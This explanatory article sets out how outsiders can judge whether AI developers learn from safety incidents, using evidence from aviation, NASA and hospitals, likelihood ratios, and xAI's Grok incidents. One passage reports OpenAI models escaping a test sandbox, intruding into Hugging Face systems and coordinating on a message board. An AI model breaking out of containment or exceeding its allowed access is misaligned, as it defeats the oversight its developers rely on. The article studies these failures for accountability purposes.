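# Judging whether an AI developer has learned from repeated safety incidents

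## What it means for a developer to learn from a failure

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models and sells them, gives them away or uses them in its own work. Its systems sometimes fail in ways that harm people or come close to it. After a serious failure, the developer usually investigates, announces some changes and says it has fixed the problem. Customers, regulators, insurers and the public then have to decide how far to trust that claim, nearly all of them without access to the company's records.

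In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI assistant that reads its clients' files and handles their email. In March the assistant emails one patient's test results to another patient of the same clinic, and the clinic notices and complains nine days later. The company apologises and publishes five changes, including a rule that a person must confirm every email with an attachment. In June the assistant puts a different client's payroll file in a folder that anyone on the internet can open. A critic and a defender of the company both have the facts right but disagree about whether it has learned. The critic concludes that it learned nothing, because private data leaked again within three months. The defender replies that it is learning fast, because no attachment has gone to the wrong person since March and the company's own staff found the second leak within two hours.

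### Incidents, causes and corrective actions

Part of the dispute is whether June was the same failure as March, and settling that requires agreed terms. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system or a safeguard failed in a way that caused harm or could have. Sources differ on whether to include events that only could have caused harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for an event that is only potentially harmful. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual of a public archive of AI failures, include near harm, but as a rule only where something outside the system stepped in. A dangerous robot's malfunction counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The broad sense is the useful one for judging whether anyone has learned,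 since a near miss and a disaster can have the same cause, and luck may determine which one happens.

A *known failure* is one that the developer had identified by a date that outsiders can establish. The March leak became a known failure no later than the day the clinic complained.

A *root cause* is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident and others like it. Engineers at NASA contrast it with the direct cause, the particular part or piece of code that failed. They observe that analysts often stop at the direct cause and fix only that, which leaves the events, conditions or organisational factors behind it to cause more failures, perhaps in related systems too. If the assistant confused two patients with similar names in March, that confusion would be the direct cause. A root cause would be that the assistant could move anything it could read to a place outside the client's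 control, with no check in between. Removing that condition would have prevented both leaks.

A *corrective action* is a change that a developer makes to stop a known failure from happening again. Quality managers distinguish it from a correction, which repairs only the single instance. *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, an explainer from the American standards body ANSI, gives reworking a faulty product as an example of a correction, and treats a later review of whether the corrective action worked as a separate step. Persuading the wrong patient to delete the test results was a correction, while the confirmation rule was a corrective action that covered only email. In parts of the American nuclear industry, the law requires corrective action. The NRC's *§ 72.172 Corrective action* obliges licensees to determine the cause of any significant defect and to act "to preclude repetition".

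The last term, *recurrence*, means a later incident that shares a cause with a known failure and began after the developer had time to fix it. Atherton and McGregor use a similar term, "variant", for a distinct incident with the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Recurrence doesn't require the same system or similar harms, because a developer that replaces its model every few months could then never repeat a failure. It does require time for a fix, because a second leak three days after the first would be little evidence of whether the developer had learned. By this definition, the June leak was a recurrence if both leaks share the missing check as a cause, but not if the only cause worth naming in March was a confusion of names. The critic and the defender therefore disagree about causes, though they may not have noticed.

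### How developers build and release models

The cause of a failure in a real system can be far removed from the visible failure, so it helps to know how developers build these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides work on the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, into six overlapping stages. Developers collect and clean data. They *pre-train* a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In *post-training*, they refine its behaviour with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises others. They typically alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications. They build the model into a system, adding features such as web access and filters against harmful content. They then deploy the system to customers, to the public or internally. After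 deployment, they monitor and update it. Many of these systems are now *agents*, models with tools such as a browser or a computer that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

A *chain of thought* is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train reasoning models to reason this way, and that the text can contain signs of misbehaviour that the final answer leaves out. The chain of thought is still an incomplete record of the model's computation.

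A fault can enter at any of these stages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. An output filter might have suppressed either behavior without fixing its cause. To tell whether a developer has fixed the cause or only suppressed the symptom, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and often the chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack this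 material. Outsiders know least about the systems that developers run internally.

### Learning in organisations

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who wrote the standard works on organisational learning in the 1970s, defined learning as detecting and correcting error. The profile *Chris Argyris* describes the two kinds they distinguished. In *single-loop learning*, an organisation corrects an error so that it can carry on with its present policies and objectives. They compare this to a thermostat, which detects that a room is too cold and turns on the heat. In *double-loop learning*, the organisation also changes its norms, policies and objectives, as if someone asked why the thermostat was set to that temperature. The invented company's confirmation rule is single-loop. The company would have shown double-loop learning if it had asked why it launched an assistant with such wide access, found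 that it had overruled its engineers to meet a sales deadline, and changed who may overrule whom.

Argyris and Schön also distinguished the *espoused theory* that people say governs their conduct from the *theory-in-use* that does govern it. The two can differ even when people sincerely describe how they would act, because few are aware of the theory they really use. A developer's published safety policy is an espoused theory, so a reader who finds it sincere still does not know whether anyone follows it under pressure. When someone in the company understands what went wrong, the organisation has not learned unless the discovery enters what Argyris and Schön call organisational memory, the shared descriptions and routines that members work from. These ideas serve better as vocabulary than as findings, because Argyris and his associates did most of the research on the models that he and Schön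 built on them.

A hospital study is more helpful for seeing what people do after a failure. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they had picked for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as a forgotten dose, and 166 were problems, such as missing supplies or information. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue the patient's care. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for colleagues. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, though patching is a plainer word. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause, and only 7% of responses qualified, even though Tucker and Edmondson included merely drawing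 someone's attention to the situation.

The nurses were neither lazy nor incompetent, and most of those who discussed the matter in interviews found it gratifying to get round an obstacle, which is part of why the underlying problems persist. A patch works at once, takes little effort and makes the person who applied it look capable. It also uses up the time needed to search for causes, and the people who could remove the cause don't hear about the problem. Managers who hear nothing may assume that nothing is wrong. In the linen case, the patch also moved the shortage to another ward.

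These percentages do not apply to AI developers, because the nurses faced small, frequent failures while patients waited, whereas a software company will generally hold some sort of inquiry after a public failure. The mechanism seems more likely to apply, because an engineer who blocks one bad output an hour after it appears on social media is in much the same position as the nurse with the linen. An outsider who then sees the bad output disappear can tell that the patch worked, but not whether anyone removed the cause.

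Removing a root cause can be single-loop learning, just as patching is. If the invented company put a check on every route by which data can leave a client's control, it would remove a root cause without changing any of its policies or objectives. For many technical failures that is enough, and an assessor should not demand that a developer change its priorities when a software change would fix the problem. Double-loop learning becomes necessary when the organisation's priorities keep producing new causes faster than its engineers remove old ones.

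### Three explanations of a developer's record

Three explanations can account for a developer's response to a failure and what happens next. *Effective learning* means the developer changed how it works and the change lowers the risk. *Insufficient change* means the changes were real but do not lower the risk enough. *Reputation management* means the response mainly changed how the developer looks.

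Effective learning, insufficient change and reputation management should each leave different evidence. If a developer has learned effectively, incidents with the same cause should become rarer for a given amount of use, and its fixes should cover more than the one case that made the news. If it has changed too little, its work should be visible, but incidents should recur just outside what that work covered, as when a developer adds a rule about email and then has a leak through a shared folder. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports a real case in which OpenAI upgraded its test security after one escape, but the upgrades did not prevent another. If a developer is managing its reputation, its effort should be concentrated where outsiders are looking.

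A developer can fail to learn from an incident without anyone being dishonest. Managers can believe in their own policy document while overseeing a response that changes only appearances, and a developer may try hard and still fall short because, as with GPT-4o, it cannot say for certain what caused the failure.

The explanations can also be true together, because one team may rebuild its safeguards while another goes on as before. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and intruded into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for those tests to measure the models' full ability. It later stated in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, one part of the company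 had a protection that another part was working without. Awareness was also uneven. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, weeks before the intrusion. A question such as "has OpenAI learned?" therefore needs to specify a particular failure in a particular part of the company's work.

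### Grading and weighing the evidence

Three kinds of evidence help show whether a developer has learned from a failure, listed here from easiest to hardest for a developer that has not learned to produce: what it says, what it has done, and what has happened since. Any company can publish an apology and a list of fixes within days. Rebuilding a system or delaying a launch costs money, and outsiders can sometimes confirm it happened, but even an expensive change may miss the cause. The later record of incidents is the most direct evidence of whether the risk fell, but it arrives last and can mislead. A developer with twice as many users may have more incidents even if its product is safer, and one that has started to look harder for incidents will find more of them.

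A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that 90 out of 100 developers that had learned effectively would publish a list like the five changes in the invented case, as would 75 out of 100 that were only managing their reputation. The ratio is 90 to 75, or 1.2, so an observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally probable should now put effective learning at only about 55%. For the June leak, assume that it shared the root cause, and that 10 out of 100 developers that had learned effectively would have such a recurrence within three months, against 40 out of 100 whose changes were insufficient. The ratio is 4 in favour of insufficient change, so an observer who began at even odds between those two explanations should now put insufficient change at 80%. All four figures are guesses, but stating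 them lets a critic dispute each one. Where several pieces of evidence are independent of one another, an observer can multiply their ratios.

Some evidence that seems damning, such as a developer's silence about the causes of an incident, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that product liability law discourages companies from writing down what went wrong, because a candid account of the causes is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. If he is right, a developer that has learned a great deal may be nearly as quiet as one that has learned nothing, so observers should give little weight to silence.

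The defender in the invented case can still point to the fall in the time taken to find a leak, from nine days to two hours. That improvement is hard to achieve through publicity alone, so it is good evidence that the company was doing more than managing its reputation. It is much weaker evidence that the company learned effectively rather than changing too little, because a company can get faster at finding leaks without fixing the condition that causes them.

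## How often organisations in other industries learn from failure

To use likelihood ratios, an assessor needs a *prior*, which is the probability they give to an explanation before looking at any evidence about the particular developer. In the example of the leaking email assistant, the observer started at even odds purely for convenience. Older industries are the natural place to look for a prior, because researchers have decades of accident records from them. The main studies of those records measure whether accidents became rarer and under what conditions, but they do not report what share of organisations learned from a failure, so estimating a prior from them takes judgement.

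### Evidence from accident records

Airlines have become much safer, but slowly. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early to mid 1980s, and Delta's from 10.9 to 1.6. Both rates fell by roughly 7% a year, and better technology and regulation probably account for part of that. Nobody could detect a 7% annual fall in a year or two of one AI developer's incidents.

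To find out how much airlines learned from their own failures, Haunschild and Sullivan studied the 1,346 accidents and incidents that 310 American carriers had between 1983 and 1997. Airlines with more of these events over the previous three years had a slightly lower rate in the current year, after allowing for their size, age, profits and the severity of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in past events went with a fall of about 0.2 events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of about 4.

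Variety in the causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, from pilot error to birds, and found that one standard deviation more variety across an airline's past events went with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 40% of the average. An executive they interviewed suggested why. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline looked for a common cause and found its own pressure for on-time departures. If both accidents had involved icing, it might only have retrained its pilots.

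Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more past events from a given cause did not go on to have fewer events from that cause, except where each event had only a single cause. This is the result closest to the situation of a developer with repeated incidents, and it is discouraging. However, they worked from official accident reports, in which a decline in "pilot error" may mean only that investigators had become less inclined to blame pilots.

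Organisations can also learn from each other's failures. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Among airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan found that the industry's accumulated experience helped carriers with mixed fleets but not those with one or two types of plane. Lessons do not spread automatically, however. British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of the Air France crash in 2000 found that Air France had never made it.

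The most optimistic of the main studies, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, a year later they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. They learned little from near misses and small failures.

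A statistical problem affects much of this research. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the airline, railway and launch studies among those that use variants of one method, which predicts each outcome from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. The paper applies this method to invented data on 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure. No learning could have occurred, but the method still produces strong evidence of learning from failure. This happens because attempts with the same number of earlier failures form a group that ends at the next failure, so every completed group is a string of successes followed by one failure. Within a group, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and each new failure seems to bring the risk back down.

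Applied to real liver transplant records, the usual method made hospitals appear to learn from deaths, but the effect was only half as large as the one it produced from random data. A corrected method, which looked at the outcome of the previous operation in about 111,600 cases, gave no sign of learning. The next patient's risk was, if anything, higher when the previous patient had died within a day. These results don't refute the earlier studies, whose methods differ from the faulty one in various ways. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only three years of events, which is close to the recommended correction, and their measure of variety is not a running total of failures. The criticism probably weakens the launch result more than theirs.

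### How long a lesson lasts

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, asked why organisations that change after a disaster so often change back. They studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004, a third of which had a serious drug error, according to Avnet's *Never Again…*, an article by one of the researchers. After such an error, a company filed fewer patent applications, ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results (Becker's Hospital Review, *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*). Then the effect weakened and other goals took over. *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (UT News, 2016) attributes this to staff turnover, reorganisation, new leaders, tension with investors and the complacency that follows a quiet period, and lists the press, lobby groups and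 government agencies as pressures to stay focused on safety. These findings mostly measure attention to safety rather than safety itself, but they suggest that a burst of safety work soon after a failure is normal and a poor guide to what the company will be doing some years later.

Estimates of how fast organisations forget differ widely. If launch organisations kept losing knowledge at their first-year rate, they would still have 70% of it after three years. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fit best when it gave full weight to the previous year's events, two-thirds to those from the year before, one-third to those from the year before that, and none to anything older. Long experience does not protect organisations from repeating failures either. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, observe that in many industrial companies the number of events has stopped falling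 and similar events seem to recur, which they attribute mainly to weak methods of analysis.

### Challenger and Columbia

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler based their theory on NASA, the American space agency, before they tested it on drug companies, so NASA's record cannot count as further support for it. The record does show in unusual detail what happens inside an organisation that fails to learn.

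On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the evening before the launch.

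NASA spent 32 months redesigning the joint and requalifying the booster before the shuttle flew again. It moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters, brought astronauts into management, let engineers take part in every level of pre-launch review and began recording all anomalies to track trends. It only partly followed the commission's recommendation to create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and whose funding came from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

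Sixteen months later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The shuttle was destroyed on its way home, and all seven crew members died. CBS News reported that foam had struck the shuttle on every flight, although NASA's rules forbade it. In October 2002, a large piece had hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers gave that event a lower classification than earlier, similar events. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

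*Why The Accident Occurred* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) concluded that the causes of the Challenger accident had returned. This cannot refer to the direct cause, because the booster joint played no part in the loss of Columbia. The number of accidents could not have supported the conclusion either. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, which is too few losses to show whether the risk had fallen (see the later section on incident rates).

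The Board relied instead on documents, staffing and budgets. It compared the paperwork for foam and O-rings and found that officials had downgraded both problems shortly before the accidents. They had closed the O-ring problem in the tracking system the month before Challenger's launch. One person held three safety posts. NASA had no systematic procedure for spotting trends and took surprisingly long to assemble trend data for the Board. The shuttle budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while managers held to a February 2004 deadline for the space station. NASA had made many of the changes recommended in 1986, but later management decisions had undone them. Engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the Board found no similar series of memos about the foam.

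The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the pattern behind both accidents the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people who repeatedly see a departure from the design without a disaster come to treat it as normal. Her paper *System Effects* describes how engineers see some damage, analyse it, judge it tolerable and fly again. They take the safe return as evidence for their judgement, and the next, slightly worse case then falls within their experience. Warnings are hard to recognise at the time because a damaged flight may be followed by several clean ones, an alarming case may seem too freakish to repeat, and a frequent problem becomes routine. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam. Senior managers and safety staff relied on the project engineers for information, so they passed the same mistaken assessment up the hierarchy.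 An AI developer could likewise know all about a failure and still not have learned from it, if its staff had reclassified the failure as acceptable.

There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff after writing a study of Challenger, so the Board's findings don't independently confirm her theory, though they agree with it. She also points out that hindsight draws attention to whatever went wrong. Some of the changes after 1986 may have prevented accidents that nobody can count. Many people at NASA, having carried out a long list of reforms since Challenger, believed that so much had changed that the two accidents could have nothing in common.

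### How AI developers differ

AI developers have fewer comparable events to learn from than airlines do. The nine largest American airlines averaged about 3 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, which investigators recorded in a common format. A developer may have only one or two serious failures of a given kind in a year, perhaps with a different model each time, which lowers the prior probability that it has learned from them. Developers do have plenty of small failures, but if they resemble the launch industry, they will learn little from them. With so few serious failures, there will also be little later evidence, so the choice of prior has more influence on the final answer.

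Rapid change in the technology raises the prior that a developer will quickly fix the direct cause of a failure, because it can alter a system prompt or a filter within hours. It also lowers the prior that the fix will last, because the developer may replace the whole model a few months later, and a fix that depended on the old model's behaviour can disappear with it.

Youth has a similarly mixed effect. Older airlines had fewer events than newer ones, and fast-growing companies have many new staff and frequent reorganisations, both of which encourage forgetting. But a young industry still has simple causes of failure left to remove. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airline accidents may have become more complex over time partly because the airlines had already dealt with the simple factors. This raises the prior probability of learning from plain technical faults, though probably not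 from failures caused by deadlines or by how a company divides responsibility.

Of these differences, weak outside investigation most clearly lowers the prior. In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum identify four ways railroads learn from accidents: analysing their own, imitating other companies' responses, adopting an outside agency's recommendations about a particular accident, and complying with rules an agency has based on patterns across the industry. The last two require an outside investigator. AI has no established counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American airline accidents, and developers cannot easily imitate one another if they keep the causes of their failures to themselves. Press attention partly makes up for this while it lasts.

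### Choosing a prior

A prior of 30% to 60% for effective learning seems defensible after a large public failure in one of the older industries. The launch study supports the upper end. The transplant records, the airlines' failure to reduce repeated causes and the hospital nurses' habit of patching problems all support the lower end or a figure below it. The range for AI developers is lower, about 20% to 50%, because there are fewer events and investigation is weaker. These figures are judgements, and they depend on exactly what the assessor is asking.

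| Claim about a serious, publicly known failure | Prior for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The same direct cause will not produce another incident within a year | 60–85% |
| Effective learning: incidents with the same root cause become clearly rarer within a year | 20–50% |
| Effective learning that still holds after three years | 10–35% |

The range in the top row is high because organisations can usually repair a specific fault after an embarrassing failure, as NASA did with the joint. The top of the three-year range applies if developers forget as slowly as launch organisations appear to, and the bottom applies if they forget more as airlines do. An assessor should move towards the upper end of a range if the failure was costly, had a single clear cause or was independently investigated, and towards the lower end if it was a near miss, had several entangled causes or was soon followed by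 a change of leadership. Most of the remaining probability is for insufficient change, because the organisations in these studies generally did change something.

The assessor should fix the prior before counting any later incidents, or those incidents will count twice. Running the calculation from both ends of the range then shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose that only effective learning and insufficient change are plausible, and that a recurrence is four times as likely under insufficient change, as the email assistant's second leak was. The 50% prior for effective learning used in that case fell to 20%, and a prior of 20% would fall to 6%, so both lead to much the same conclusion. If the evidence is instead three times as likely under effective learning, a prior of 20% rises to 43% and a prior of 50% rises to 75%. The evidence is then too weak to show whether the developer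 has learned effectively, and the assessor should report both figures.

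## Establishing what the developer knew and what it promised

After setting a prior, the assessor turns to the particular developer and first establishes when it knew of the failure. An error of a few months in this date can make a recurrence look like a new failure. The assessor then records the cause the developer gave, lists every measure it promised with a date and a responsible person, and rewrites each promise as a prediction that could prove false.

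### Dating the knowledge

The safest date to use for when a developer knew about a failure is the day it described the failure in public, because nobody can dispute that it knew by then. This is usually the latest possible date, since somebody noticed the problem before the company issued a statement. Regulators' letters, customers' complaints and internal messages released in court can support an earlier date. An assessor should record both the earliest date supported by some evidence and the date that is beyond dispute.

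Courts face the same problem, which they treat as a question of *notice*. A person has actual notice of a danger if they saw it or were told about it, and constructive notice if a reasonably careful person in their position would have found out. When a customer slips on a puddle in a supermarket, the owner can be liable even if no employee saw the water, provided it was there long enough for staff to have found it. Constructive notice suits the assessment of AI developers because an outsider can often measure how long a failure was publicly visible without access to company files.

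### Whose knowledge counts

"The company knew" may mean that one engineer knew, that a team had discussed the problem or that the chief executive had heard about it. American courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, even if one understands the rule for reporting withdrawals and another handles them. Other courts have refused to find fraudulent intent by combining what different people knew.

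It can be reasonable to excuse leaders whom a warning never reached. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, most of which turn out not to matter, so somebody has to filter them, and even a good filter will sometimes drop an important one. A warning that stopped three levels below the chief executive is also not evidence that the chief executive ignored it.

But leaders shape what information reaches them. They decide how many safety staff to hire, whom those staff report to and what happens to people who bring bad news. If ignorance excused them, they would have an incentive to avoid hearing about problems. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned roughly this way in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream that had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of listeria and had not passed them to the directors. The court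 let a shareholder's suit against the directors proceed because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety.

The argument against excusing leaders is the stronger one when judging whether an organisation learns. A stalled warning is weak evidence about anyone's good faith, but it means the people who could have ordered a fix did not know one was needed. The assessor should therefore record when someone first knew of the problem and when someone with the authority to act first knew. A long gap between these dates is itself a failure. One stalled warning may be bad luck, but if another stalls at the same point after the company has found out about the first, the company has not fixed its reporting.

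### Hindsight

Anyone assembling these dates already knows what happened next, which distorts how they read the evidence. Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been, based on that account. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among people who were not told a result. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates were still too high.

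Going from 34% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. An assessor who makes this mistake has in effect updated on evidence that does not exist, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

An assessor can guard against hindsight bias by judging the developer only on records from before the incident, including warnings about things that never happened. Missing the memo that proved right was an ordinary mistake if it was one of forty equally urgent memos, but is much harder to excuse if it was one of two. Documents are better evidence than interviews because people misremember their past forecasts as closer to what later happened, as Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found in a companion study.

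### Turning a promise into a prediction

In May 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, promised a "24/7 monitoring team" to respond to incidents that its automated systems missed. One person on each shift would be enough to meet that promise. An assessor can make it testable by specifying who is responsible, when the work starts, what counts as an incident, how fast the team must act and where outsiders can see the result. For example, a testable version could require a named manager's team, from 1 June 2025, to correct or switch off any public Grok behaviour that breaks xAI's own rules, to do so within two hours of the first public example, and to publish the times of that example and of the team's response.

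xAI never agreed to that version, so missing the two-hour limit would not make it a promise-breaker. The rewritten promise measures whether the team was any use. The assessor should choose the limit before looking at later incidents, since anyone who already knows how long the next one lasted can pick a number that convicts or acquits.

Companies can make testable promises when a regulator presses them. In May 2026 X, the social network where Grok answers publicly, made commitments to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, about illegal hate and terrorist posts. The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* reports that X promised to review suspected posts within 24 hours on average, assess at least 85% within 48 hours and send Ofcom performance data every quarter. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that, after the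 first quarterly report in October, Ofcom found that X was reviewing posts faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content. The speed targets did not cover removal, so a prediction should include the result that matters as well as the activity meant to produce it.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that mentioned Donald Trump or xAI founder Elon Musk spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an instruction added by a rogue employee and said the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, according to aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. By then xAI knew that one employee could change the chatbot's standing instructions without review. Reversing the instruction fixed the immediate problem but not its cause.

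The corrective actions came in May, after Grok's unprompted remarks about genocide in South Africa. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. In a statement that IT-Online quotes at length, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and let the public comment on every change, to add checks to stop employees modifying the prompt without review, and to set up the monitoring team. It did not name a person responsible for any of the three. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first. If xAI had introduced effective review checks in February, they could have prevented the May incident.

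In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI traced this to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had unexpectedly restored a set of deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one of these instructions, which told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a different explanation from Musk, who wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed its published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek considers the model's training a likely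 contributor too. An assessor should record all of these causes, because each calls for a different fix.

The measures promised in May could have helped in July, though how much depends on details that xAI has not published. The review checks could have prevented the incident if they covered both the prompt and the code that restored the old instructions. They would not have stopped a bad change that reviewers approved, and reviewers may have approved the weekend's new wording. xAI published that wording before the antisemitic posts, but this could prevent harm only if someone objected in time and xAI listened. The monitoring team could have shortened the incident. Whether it missed the two-hour limit depends on when the first antisemitic post appeared within those 16 hours.

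According to records from the time, xAI had learned in May that a few words in a prompt could change Grok's behaviour in unrelated conversations. It therefore had good reason to test a change of tone, such as the weekend's new wording, before releasing it. Praise of Hitler in particular would have been much harder to foresee, though hindsight makes the new wording look like an obvious mistake.

xAI made new promises in July. On the day of the posts it said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) records. Days later it said that it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse".

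### The sexualised images

xAI opened image generation and editing in Grok to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit, and X filled with sexualised pictures of real people who had not consented, some of them apparently children. The research group AI Forensics studied images from the week of 25 December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them, Computer Weekly reports.

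When xAI knew of the problem is harder to establish here than for the text incidents. Fifteen consumer groups asked for an investigation of its image tool on 15 August 2025, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). They wrote to enforcement offices, so their letter does not prove that xAI had actual notice. The letter is also only partial notice of what happened in December, because in August the tool was in a separate app that put some obstacles in the way of using real photographs. On 19 September the European Commission sent X questions about Grok, some of them about the antisemitic posts, IT-Online reports. xAI had actual notice of the image problem no later than 5 January 2026, when Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to respond, according to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok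 deepfakes*. Constructive notice probably dates from December, because so much of the material was already public.

There is also some evidence about what the leadership knew. Masnick and Bode describe Musk asking Grok to put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini, and answering "perfect". Musk therefore knew about the trend, but a joke about himself does not show that he knew about the children. New Mexico, which sued Musk and his companies on 1 December 2026, alleges that employees, testers and users gave repeated warnings, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release does not date them. A former engineer has also sued, claiming that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If the courts establish when those warnings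 came and who received them, we may learn that xAI knew months earlier than the current evidence shows.

X cannot use its risk assessments as a defence. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports X had produced under European law mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to assess Grok. If she is right, any ignorance of Grok's risks came from X's failure to assess them. She also cites internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would leave few people to receive a warning or staff a round-the-clock rota.

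Delouya reports in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* that on 14 January 2026 xAI said Grok would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing" on X. This is xAI's most specific promise, but it is narrow. According to the Illinois Attorney General, attorneys general from a large group of states, including New Mexico, asked xAI to explain how it would make sure that Grok could no longer produce such images.

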